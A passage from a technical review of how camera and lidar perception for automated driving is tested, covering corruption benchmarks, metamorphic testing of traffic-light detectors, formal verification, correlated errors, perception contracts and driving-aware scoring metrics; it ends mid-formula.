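Detectors that combine camera and lidar lose less accuracy on corrupted data than older figures might suggest. The score of the detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) fell from 74.9 to an average of 68.5 over the 20 corruption types of nuScenes-C, a loss of 8.5%. An earlier detector, RoboFusion, had almost the same relative loss but scored 4.6 points lower under corruption. These losses aren't comparable with Faster R-CNN's on Cityscapes, because the task, sensors and corruption strength all differ.

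Results also depend on which sensor's data is corrupted. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that corrupted lidar data reduced accuracy much more than corrupted camera images did, for every detector tested. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a module that lets a detector combining camera and lidar keep working when either sensor is missing or corrupted. Neither finding applies to traffic lights, because only the camera can detect their colour. KITTI and nuScenes also lack labels for traffic light states, as Polley and colleagues note, so corrupted versions of these datasets can't be used to test whether a system recognises those states.

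Artificial weather may not resemble real weather. In real fog, the share of a lamp's light that reaches the camera directly falls with distance d as exp(−βd), where β depends on the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, 67% arrives from 20 metres away but only 14% from 100 metres. A filter that adds the same haze to the whole image therefore makes near lights too faint or distant ones too clear. Similarly, drawing rain streaks on an image of a dry scene doesn't add the reflection of a red lamp in a wet road.

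Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors which improved on their artificial corruptions also improved on real rain, snow and darkness. This supports using the corruptions to compare detectors, but not using a score under artificial snow to predict performance in real snow. They also insist that developers must not train on the test corruptions, because networks can learn one distortion without becoming more robust to others. According to *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network*, some recent detectors were nevertheless trained on the same corruptions later used to test them.

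### Broken cameras and several frames

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 camera failures, including dirt, ice, condensation, dead pixels, a broken lens and a missing colour filter, with 103 settings in total. They applied each setting to images of German, Italian and Belgian traffic signs and ran three neural networks on the altered images.

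The best network classified 99.35% of single frames correctly on clean images of German signs. Horizontal or vertical banding lowered its accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and a broken lens, ice, noise or extreme brightness lowered it far more. Atif and colleagues then used the network to classify three successive frames and trained a second, simpler classifier to combine the outputs. On the German signs, this raised accuracy to 100% for six failures: blur, colour fringes, condensation, dead pixels, dirt and unprocessed colour data. It didn't solve the problems caused by broken lenses, extreme brightness, ice or noise. On the Italian and Belgian signs, the same method reached 100% only for colour fringes.

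Combining frames works best when errors are independent. If a network misreads each frame independently with a probability of 10%, a majority vote over three frames is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. A crack in the lens appears in every frame, so the errors tend to recur and voting helps much less. The same limit applies to the nine-detection buffer in ATLAS.

The study tested only classification, so the networks did not have to find the signs first. Its images are close-ups, so a picture of dirt that might cover a whole windscreen was laid over a single sign. Losing the colour filter would probably be worse for traffic lights than for signs, because a grey image still shows a sign's shape and symbol but only the position of a traffic light's lit lamp.

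### Changes with a predictable answer

Even without labels, a tester may know how the output should respond to a change. Adding light rain to an image shouldn't alter the state of the traffic light, and recolouring a red lamp as green should change the output from red to green. Metamorphic testing uses such relations. If m(x) is the detector's output for image x and τ is the change, the relation for rain or blur is

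m(τ(x)) = m(x)

and the relation for a change to the light itself is

m(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

For example, if τ moves the lamp 20 pixels to the right, the detected box should also move 20 pixels to the right. An unexpected difference means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Both outputs can be wrong even when a relation holds, since a detector that misses the light in both images satisfies the first relation.

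*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to traffic lights with 12 changes. Four imitate weather (rain, snow, fog and lens flare) and three imitate camera effects (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur). The other five recolour, move, add, rotate or shrink the lights. To swap red and green, for instance, the tool cuts out each light, shifts its hue, turns it upside down so that red is still at the top, and blends it back into the scene. It recolours all the red and green lights in an image together so that two signals for the same lane don't contradict each other.

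The tests altered labelled images from the LISA and Bosch datasets, so the labels could be carried over and violations measured as a loss of mAP. Across four detectors, mAP fell by 39.8% on average. Shrinking the traffic lights had the smallest effect, reducing mAP by 17.1%. Fog reduced it by 50.3%, motion blur by 63.5% and rotation by 63.9%.

A large drop in performance isn't always dangerous. Rotation turns vertical traffic signals into horizontal ones, so a failure on rotated images matters in Japan but not in a city without horizontal signals. The tests also applied each change at only one strength. The motion blur used a filter 15 pixels wide, several times the width of a distant lamp, and a milder filter would presumably have reduced performance less.

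Reviewers judged 27.9% of the altered images unnatural. The share was under 10% for rain, exposure, blur and shrinking, but between 32% and 56% for the other changes. Lens flare was often added to night scenes, and many of the rejected snow and fog images had lights that no human could see. The best possible output for such a light is "unknown", but the label carried over from the original image is still "red", so a detector that gives the best answer is marked wrong. When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the drop was smaller for the two detectors they rechecked.

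They then retrained the detectors with some altered images. YOLOv5 had scored 0.615 on the original LISA test images and 0.422 on average across the altered ones. After retraining on all 12 changes, it scored 0.608 on the altered images, and its score on the originals rose slightly. This shows that a detector can learn to handle these filters. The same tool produced the altered images for both training and testing, so the retrained detectors remain untested in real rain.

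### Disagreement between detectors

Disagreement between detectors run on the same image is another sign of difficulty. If some are confident and others find nothing, the image is probably near the limit of what such detectors can handle. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested for such disagreement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They ran five detectors, all trained on COCO, on images of a stop sign in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car approached the sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) whatever the detectors reported, so this was a component-level test despite the simulator.

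At each distance from the sign, they took the five confidence scores, set any score below 0.20 to zero, and computed the mean and standard deviation. If three detectors report the sign with confidence 0.9 and two miss it, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, which indicates strong disagreement. Passing required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and to stay at or above that level afterwards.

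The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of occlusion, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect among the weather settings. The second set added 1,056 scenes with harsher weather and more ways to hide or alter the sign. Some of the published cases are:

| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean reaches 0.75 for good |
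|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sign fully visible | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Night with rain, cloud and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Clear day, altered colours and texture on the sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |

Vassilev and colleagues present these cases as evidence that combined conditions make perception worse, though the effect here is small. The ambulance alone delays recognition to about 13 metres, and bad weather shortens that distance by another metre or two. Bad weather also made the output less stable. On the rainy night, the mean rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell back to 0.55 three metres later, although the car was getting closer. A planner that had begun to brake might have stopped braking at that point.

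Agreement between the detectors can be just as worrying. In a recording from a real car at 25 mph, a person stood partly in front of the stop sign, and all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. The standard deviation was close to zero, as it is when all five are confidently right. The five were trained on the same photographs, so they may well fail in the same situations. A tester therefore also has to look at the mean, and know from another source that a sign is there.

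The pass mark is too lenient in the rain. Vassilev and colleagues compute the stopping distance in metres as sr/3.6 + s²/(250f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48.3 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The researchers used the dry figure for every simulated scene. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would therefore pass, even though the car could slide past the line.

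They acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and produces no motion blur at speed. Some of the lighting is also questionable. They describe one scene as severe sun glare, but its sun is 10 degrees below the horizon, the same setting they use for night in other scenes.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten levels instead of three for each of the five weather settings, the number of scenes would grow from 972 to 400,000. Vassilev and colleagues suggest random sampling or a search that concentrates on ranges of settings where the detectors already disagree.

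### Guarantees within a small bound

All of these tests check a finite number of images, and a failure may lie between two of them. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every image in a defined set. Usually this set contains all images that differ from a given image x by at most ε in each pixel value. A classifier is locally robust at x if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

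*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes how this works with Marabou, a verification tool, in a spaceflight application. The tool searches for an image within the bounds that the network assigns to a different class. It can prove that there is none, return one as a counterexample, or run out of time. A common type of network unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Each case is linear, so the solver can handle it with ordinary linear constraints, but verification becomes difficult because every unit whose input could be negative or positive may double the number of cases.

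An attack algorithm searches for a harmful change to an image, but failing to find one does not prove the image safe. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly. If an attack finds harmful changes for 30 of them and a verifier proves another 55 safe, the worst-case accuracy is between 55% and 70%, with 15 images undecided.

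Limiting the change in each pixel value to at most ε suits an attacker who can alter pixel values slightly, but it fits rain and glare poorly. A typical limit is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas low sun can lift a dark pixel on the signal housing from 40 to 255, a change of 215. To include the glare, the tester would have to set ε to at least 215. But turning a red lamp with RGB values (230, 40, 40) into a green one with (40, 230, 120) changes no value by more than 190. The enlarged set would therefore contain images in which the light really is green, and a classifier could only be "robust" by giving the same answer for red and green.

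A small bound includes faint noise patterns that no weather would produce. Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) object in *VATLD*, a study of traffic light detectors at Bosch, that such noise has no physical meaning and gives engineers little idea of what to fix. The proof also covers only one image and its near neighbours, so it does not extend to the next frame, in which the lamp has moved by a few pixels.

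A better-fitting set would vary a few physical quantities, such as brightness or the camera's position, so that all pixels change together. The competition report *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) cites several papers that certify networks against camera motion in this way. Rain is harder because no known short formula describes all its effects on an image.

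Some researchers let a network learn the variation from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to turn dark images of traffic signs into realistic daylight ones, using the ten largest classes of a German dataset. When the brightness changed, ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy, and classifiers trained with the generated images did 10 to 20% better. Gou and colleagues similarly learned attributes such as colour, brightness and background from images of traffic lights, and searched for combinations that made a detector fail. An engineer can see from such a failure that, for example, the lamp was too dark. But the search covers only the kinds of variation present in the examples, so the network is unlikely to generate a branch across the lamp if no training image shows one.

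## Why component errors do not translate directly into driving errors

If a detector misses a red light in ten frames, the car may drive as it would have anyway or it may cross the stop line, but the detector's score is the same in both cases. Shen and colleagues call this the "AI-to-system semantic gap". They explain that an error may have no effect because the object is still too far away to matter or because a later stage, such as tracking, corrects the error. But the pipeline can also turn a small error into a dangerous one.

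### Distance to the stop line

Suppose a car travels at speed v, reacts after a time t and then brakes at a constant rate a. It stops after a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), braking takes 96 metres at 1 m/s² and 16 metres at 6 m/s², roughly the rate of an emergency stop on a dry road. Polley and colleagues measured the gentler rate in tests with professional drivers braking for red lights they could see from far away. Harder braking is less comfortable and makes a rear-end collision more likely. ATLAS's average reaction time of 184 milliseconds adds 2.6 metres, bringing the totals to 99 and 19 metres.

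The same formula gives the braking a car needs if its pipeline can first recognise a red light at a given distance:

| Distance to the stop line | Braking needed from 50 km/h | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170 m | 0.6 m/s² | Gentle stop |
| 99 m | 1.0 m/s² | Gentle stop |
| 60 m | 1.7 m/s² | Firmer stop |
| 30 m | 3.5 m/s² | Hard braking |
| 19 m | 5.9 m/s² | Emergency stop |
| 10 m | 13 m/s² | The car crosses the line |

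If the detector misses a red light for a second at 150 metres, the outcome does not change because the car still has plenty of room to stop. But if a lorry hides the light until the car is 30 metres from the line, and the detector then misses it for a second, the car travels another 14 metres before its normal reaction time starts. Braking at 6 m/s², it crosses the line at about 20 km/h.

Recall counts both misses equally. If a tester samples frames evenly from the last 170 metres of an approach, 42% come from beyond 99 metres, where a short miss is harmless. The boundaries also depend on the road surface. With Vassilev and colleagues' friction value for a wet road, the car can brake at only about 2.5 m/s², so the last point at which it can stop moves from 19 to 42 metres.

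The consequences also depend on what the car does when it has no reading. ATLAS treats an unknown state as red, so it would already be braking for the light behind the lorry. For ATLAS, the dangerous error is to read a red light as green.

### Filters and errors with a common cause

Extend the earlier three-frame majority vote to nine frames, each of which the detector again misreads with a probability of 10%. The vote is wrong if at least five frames are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

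Σ C(9,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, which is about 0.09%.

If all nine frames share one cause of error, such as glare, they are all right or all wrong, and the vote is wrong 10% of the time. In a mixed case, glare might spoil every frame on 5% of approaches, while on the others each frame fails independently 5.3% of the time. The overall frame error rate is still 10%, but the vote is wrong about 5% of the time. A component-level test that scores frames one by one would give the same result for all three detectors.

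Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, assume that frames less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated and frames ten metres apart hardly at all. This is an unmeasured rule of thumb. At 50 km/h, the nine detections in the ATLAS buffer cover only about 3 metres of road, so they are probably worth far fewer than nine independent readings.

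Persistence matters even more when a system reacts to a run of errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and five further misses lead to a crash. Consider two detectors that each miss the vehicle in 10% of frames:

- The first misses frames independently. The probability that it misses 14 given frames in a row is 10⁻¹⁴.
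- The second has a 90% chance of missing the next frame whenever it has missed the current one. Once it starts missing, the run lasts at least 14 frames with probability 0.9¹³ ≈ 25%. A run that long begins about once every 400 frames, or every 20 seconds.

Both detectors have a recall of 90%.

Many trackers nevertheless assume that a detector's errors are independent from one step to the next. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) give the example of a distant black car that a lidar detector loses for three steps and then finds again. Suppose the tracker initially puts the probability that the car exists at 99.9% and assumes a 5% chance of missing a real car at each step. If it treats the misses as independent, the probability falls to 11% after the third miss. If it allows for the car becoming temporarily undetectable, the probability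 is 87.5%. This change improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

A filter that multiplies evidence from frame to frame can also become overconfident about the color of a traffic light. If each of three frames fits green nine times better than red, the filter computes a combined ratio of 9³ = 729 to 1 in favor of green, even if a single reflection caused all three readings.

A second network can also fail for the same reason as the first. If each network fails with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then according to Gottschalk and colleagues both fail together with a probability of about

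ρp + p²

If two networks each fail in 0.1% of cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 11 in a million. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600 in a million, which is not much better than the 1,000 for a single network.

Correlations of this size were measured on small images of letters and everyday objects. Networks trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Using separate training data lowered this to 0.57–0.66, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. Simple image classification may not be representative of driving, and a camera and a lidar may well have less in common than two networks that process the same image. But lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, and ATLAS sends its two camera streams to copies of the same detector.

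Independence between errors also affects how much testing is necessary. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that testing the whole sensing system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. It avoids this by assuming errors in different sensing subsystems are approximately independent, so testers can check each subsystem on much less data. But Gottschalk and colleagues point out that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

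### When one detection is enough

Some systems remember a detected traffic sign until the car has passed it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports this behaviour in three of four commercial cars and analyses how it affects attacks. The same reasoning applies to ordinary errors.

Divide the approach into n moments, each long enough for a detection to enter the memory. If pᵢ is the probability that the system misses a real sign at moment i, and moments are independent, it misses the sign on the whole approach with probability

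p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A false sign needs only one success. If qᵢ is the probability of a false detection at moment i, the false sign enters the memory with probability

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

With 20 moments and the same probability at each, the results are:

| Probability of an error at each moment | Real sign missed throughout | False sign remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 18% |
| 10% | 10⁻²⁰ | 88% |
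| 50% | About 1 in a million | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 12% | Almost 100% |

A detector that misses a sign half the time would do badly in a component-level test, but with this memory the car would hardly ever miss the sign altogether. A false detection rate of 1% would be a good result in the same test, yet the car could react to a nonexistent sign on almost one approach in five.

Wang and colleagues prove that creating a false sign is never harder than hiding a real one when both attacks have the same success rate at each moment. They also show why an average success rate can mislead. An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50%, but it never hides a real sign and always creates a false one.

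A slower car has more chances to detect a sign. If the sign is visible for 100 metres and a detection must last a second, the car has about 7 chances at 50 km/h and 14 at 25 km/h. An attack that prevents detection at each chance 90% of the time, independently of the others, would hide the sign for the whole approach 47% of the time at 50 km/h and 22% of the time at 25 km/h.

The independence assumption is doubtful here too. If the 50% miss rate arises because branches completely cover half the signs, the car misses half of all signs, not one in a million. A car also can't use the same kind of memory for a traffic light, because the light may change before the car arrives. ATLAS therefore lets its detections expire after three seconds, and a false green matters only if it is still in the buffer when the car has to decide whether to stop.

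### Delay, wrong matches and feedback

A longer filter removes more isolated errors but takes longer to register a real change. At 20 frames a second, extending a single-camera majority vote from nine frames to 41 increases the time a new colour needs to reach a majority from 0.25 seconds to 1.05.

Now suppose the light turns yellow when the car is 52 metres from the line, the detector makes no errors, and the planner brakes at no more than 2 m/s². With the shorter vote, the car has 48.5 metres left when it recognises the change, just enough to stop. With the longer vote, it has 37 metres left and would have to brake at 2.6 m/s². If the planner drives through when it can't stop within its limit, the car reaches the line 0.7 seconds after a three-second yellow ends.

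Errors can also add up across components that all meet their own specifications. Suppose the specifications for a pipeline like the one in ATLAS allow a heading error of one degree and a map error of 0.3 metres. At 100 metres, these can together shift a ray by 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0 metres. That is enough to cause the wrong match described earlier, in which something hides the lamp for traffic going straight on and the system matches the right-turn lamp to the hidden lamp's position. If the hidden lamp is red and the right-turn arrow is green, the wrong pictogram halves the weight of the green detections, but green still wins if the buffer contains no other detections. The car then has a green reading for a red light, even though the detector correctly identified the only lamp it could see and the heading and map errors were within their limits.

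In a closed loop, an error also affects the next input. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

Here x is the true state of the car and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds, and e stands for environmental conditions such as fog. Perception h turns these into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and f describes how the car then moves.

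This feedback often helps. If one misread frame makes the car drift slightly left, the next correctly read frame brings it back. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that an analysis of the whole system can disregard occasional misclassifications, because the physical world changes smoothly.

But feedback can also amplify the effect of a delay. Suppose a lane-keeping controller removes the whole measured offset from the lane centre at each step. With accurate, immediate readings, it eliminates an offset of 10 cm in one step. But if equally accurate readings arrive two steps late, a steady offset of 10 cm becomes 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40 cm over the next eight steps, and the swings keep growing. Real controllers correct more gradually, which makes them less sensitive to delay. Polley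 and colleagues note that a traffic-light output that flickers between red and green can make the car alternately brake and accelerate.

### Searching for the errors that matter

Testing every possible image in every driving situation is impossible, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) narrows the search for a case in which the system breaks a stated requirement, called "falsification", by first finding the situations in which a perception error could matter.

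Their main example is a simulated emergency braking system that must not hit a stationary car ahead. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier to warn of the car. The search has five steps:

1. Assume that the classifier is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
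3. Keep the situations that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2. Dreossi and colleagues call these the "region of uncertainty".
4. Generate images for these situations, varying the other car's distance, sideways position and brightness, and find those that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the whole system with these errors and check for collisions.

With the image classifier AlexNet, a misclassification caused a crash when the car started 40 metres from the obstacle at 25 mph (40 km/h), but not when it started 45 metres away at the same speed. At 27 mph and 45 metres the car crashed, but it stopped in time when the researchers moved the obstacle sideways to where AlexNet recognised it. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away. This had no effect because the system uses radar at that distance.

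In a second simulation, a network had to recognise cows on the road. It was 95% accurate on its validation images, but most of the runs with images it misclassified ended in a collision. A network with 95% accuracy can therefore still make errors that the rest of this simple system could not correct. The researchers selected the images for these runs because the network got them wrong, so the result does not show how often such a car would crash.

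For red lights, the method would leave a larger region to search, because no radar takes over near the stop line. At 50 km/h, a car with perfect recognition and the reaction time used above can stop for any red light that becomes visible at least 19 metres away. A car that always reads red as green never stops, so the region of uncertainty includes every approach with at least 19 metres of visibility. As with attack algorithms, searching this region can find failures but can't rule them out.

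### Perception contracts

Engineers often verify a complex system one component at a time, stating what each component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. As Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, two components can be combined only if the first one's guarantees satisfy the second one's assumptions. In the example with the hidden lamp, the specifications limited the heading and map errors separately but did not ensure that the matching step could handle both together.

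Such gaps may be common. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of research on cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by software), found that safety guarantees often rest on unstated assumptions about perception.

A perception contract works backwards from what the car must do to the errors it can tolerate. For each true state x, the contract M(x) lists the outputs that perception may give. Let R be a set of safe states in which the controller can keep the car, provided that perception is perfect. The contract must meet two conditions:

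- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is also in R. If perception keeps to the contract, the car stays safe.
- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every environment e that the contract covers, the real output h(x, e) is in M(x). The perception system actually keeps to the contract.

A car that approaches a red light without accelerating and brakes at no more than 3 m/s² can stop in time if it is at least v²/6 from the line, ignoring reaction time. At 50 km/h, this distance is 32 metres. The contract allows any output if the car is farther away than this by at least one frame of travel, about 0.7 metres. Otherwise the output must be "red". Misreading a frame therefore breaks the contract at 32.5 metres but not at 60 metres. Even at 32.5 metres, the car might still stop before the line, since it could brake harder than the contract assumes.

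The first condition can be checked by calculation, but the second needs tests because it depends on how a real network performs in real weather. Hsieh and colleagues studied a simulated lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They replaced the perception network with a simple function that gives a range of estimates around the fitted average. They made each range as large as the safety requirement allowed, used software tools to check that the system stayed safe, and measured how often the real network's output fell within the range. The output did so more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but much less often in others. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) later applied contracts to aircraft landing and drone flight, and found that a low sun could make the system unsafe.

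*The missing link* (2021) proposes a similar connection for safety cases, in which engineers first work out which patterns of perception errors are hazardous for the vehicle, then collect evidence that the component avoids them. The 14 consecutive misses in the stopped-car example are such a pattern. A requirement in this form distinguishes the two detectors that both have 90% recall, which their average scores can't do.

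Miao and colleagues used contracts to correct perception while the car was driving. They simulated a car following another in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. All 54 runs were safe when the car used the true state from the simulator. When it used real lane and vehicle detectors, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The five bad-weather settings were deliberately extreme, so this failure rate is not typical.

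Their correction uses the contract in reverse to estimate which true states could have produced a reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. For example, if a reading of 30 metres could mean that the car ahead is anywhere from 22 to 34 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 22 metres away. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average.

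In the 12 remaining failures, the true state fell outside the estimated set, so the conformance condition did not hold. On separate test data, the condition held for 91.2% of readings. If violations were spread evenly, almost every run of 100 readings would contain at least one, so some of the 33 safe runs probably contained violations too. The results also differed greatly between controllers, and no score for the detectors alone could have predicted this. With the same detectors and correction method, one controller was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather runs, another in 12 and the third in 6.

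Contracts based on test data may also fail when the car meets new conditions. Peper and colleagues address this with a guarantee that multiplies two probabilities. The first is a lower limit on the probability of a safe run, as long as the perception errors stay within the ranges in their model. The second is the probability that the errors in the new environment fit those ranges. If these are 95% and 80%, the overall probability of a safe run is at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. They have tested this only on a simulated waypoint-following task and a simple benchmark in which a car must climb a hill.

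*CUBICS* (2026) also adjusts its guarantees to the situation, with a separate contract for each set of operating conditions. So far it covers only individual components and leaves combining their contracts to future work. A traffic light pipeline would need that step, because its detector, map matching, filter and planner all affect whether the car stops.

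## Perception scores that take driving into account

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, needed three days on a graphics card to test one detector in a driving simulator, but only about four minutes to compute its scores from logged data. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep the speed of open-loop testing while weighting each error by its likely effect on the vehicle.

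One common score already goes slightly beyond mAP. The nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after the dataset, is for detectors that place boxes in 3D. It accepts a detection if its centre is close enough to that of the real object, and combines mAP with the average errors e₁ to e₅ in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the accepted detections:

NDS = ½ [mAP + (1/5) Σ (1 − min(1, eₖ))]

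A wrong speed estimate for a detected object lowers NDS but not mAP. But missing a car in a side street still lowers NDS as much as missing one directly ahead.

### Comparing the plans

One way to judge an error's importance is to see how much it changes the vehicle's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. The planner receives a map and the objects around the car, divides the area into squares 0.3 metres wide, and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at each quarter of a second over the next four seconds. The tester runs it once with the true objects o* and once with the objects that detector A finds in the sensor data s. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

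PKL(A) = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) )

where x_{t+Δ} is the car's position at a time Δ after the present moment t. The KL-divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is zero if the two are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

Suppose the planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. A car is standing in the lane ahead, and given the true scene the planner assigns stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the car and that probability falls to 20%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car at the roadside, which recall counts as an equal error, the probability falls only to 88% and the divergence is 0.002.

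The divergence would also be 1.15 if the road were clear and a phantom object lowered the probability of driving on from 90% to 20%. PKL measures how much an error changes the plan, but not whether the new plan is dangerous or merely hesitant.

When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL penalised the loss of near or fast vehicles more heavily, while NDS stayed about the same. They also asked crowdworkers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous, using scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed. Of 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and in any case their opinions don't show how a car would have driven.

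Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that PKL depends on one particular planner. If the score is poor, the tester can't tell whether a better planner would have coped with the same detections. Their alternative is to learn a cost function c from human driving. It adds up penalties for things such as straying from the lane, steering or braking hard, and coming close to other road users, with weights that make the human drivers' paths cheaper than similar ones. The gradient of c with respect to another road user's position indicates how strongly a small error in that position would affect planning. With N road users, the weighted error is

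(1/N) Σₐ f(|∇ₐc|) × errorₐ

where f is a weight that increases with the gradient. In one simulated encounter, two forecasts of an oncoming vehicle's path were equally inaccurate, but one veered into the car's path and the other away from it. The gradients were 0.90 and 0.21, and the weighted error of the forecast that veered into the car's path was 25% higher.

To score detectors, Ivanovic and Pavone divide the permitted distance between the predicted and true centres by 1 + |∇c|. If the usual limit is 2 metres and |∇c| is 1, the predicted centre must be within 1 metre of the true one. The detector must therefore locate important objects more accurately, but missing an object altogether lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the object matters. The approach also depends on assumptions about driving, because someone has to choose the terms in the cost function.

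### Boxes that leave part of an obstacle uncovered

Geometric scores need neither a planner nor a cost function. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, whose title stands for "uncompromising spatial constraints", require a predicted box to cover the whole obstacle as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the obstacle. They measure coverage in the camera view as intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the share of the true box's area that the predicted box covers. For distance, they compare the nearest, leftmost and rightmost corners of the two boxes as seen from the car. If dᵢ is the true distance to corner i and d̂ᵢ the predicted one, the average distance ratio is

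ADR = [ Πᵢ dᵢ / max(d̂ᵢ, dᵢ) ]^(1/3)

and the score for one detection is

USC = IoGT × ADR

Suppose a van 5 metres long is 10 metres ahead, and the camera points at the centre of its rear. One detector places a box of the right size 1 metre too far away, and another places it 1 metre too near. Both boxes have an IoU of 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The farther box looks smaller and covers only (10/11)² ≈ 83% of the van in the camera view. Its distance ratio is about 0.91, so its USC is 0.75. The nearer box covers the van completely and gets a USC of 1.

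The mean over detections and then over classes is called mAUSC. It includes only detections that match a real object, so Liao and colleagues average it with NDS, which also reflects missed and phantom objects:

NDS-USC = ½ (NDS + mAUSC)

The new score, mAUSC, can rank detectors differently from mAP and NDS. For objects within 10 metres, the camera-based detector PGD scored higher than its predecessor FCOS3D on mAP and NDS, but lower on mAUSC.

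A box that is 1 metre too near gets the same USC as a perfect one, although it may make the car brake too early. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore also use a version of IoU that still rises as the box gets more accurate, but gives more weight to the parts of an obstacle closest to the car. Adding this measure to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%.

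### Counting only objects the car could hit

Zone-based scores give missed objects extra weight only if the car could hit them. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, decide this with the safe distances from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car that follows another, the safe distance is

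d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

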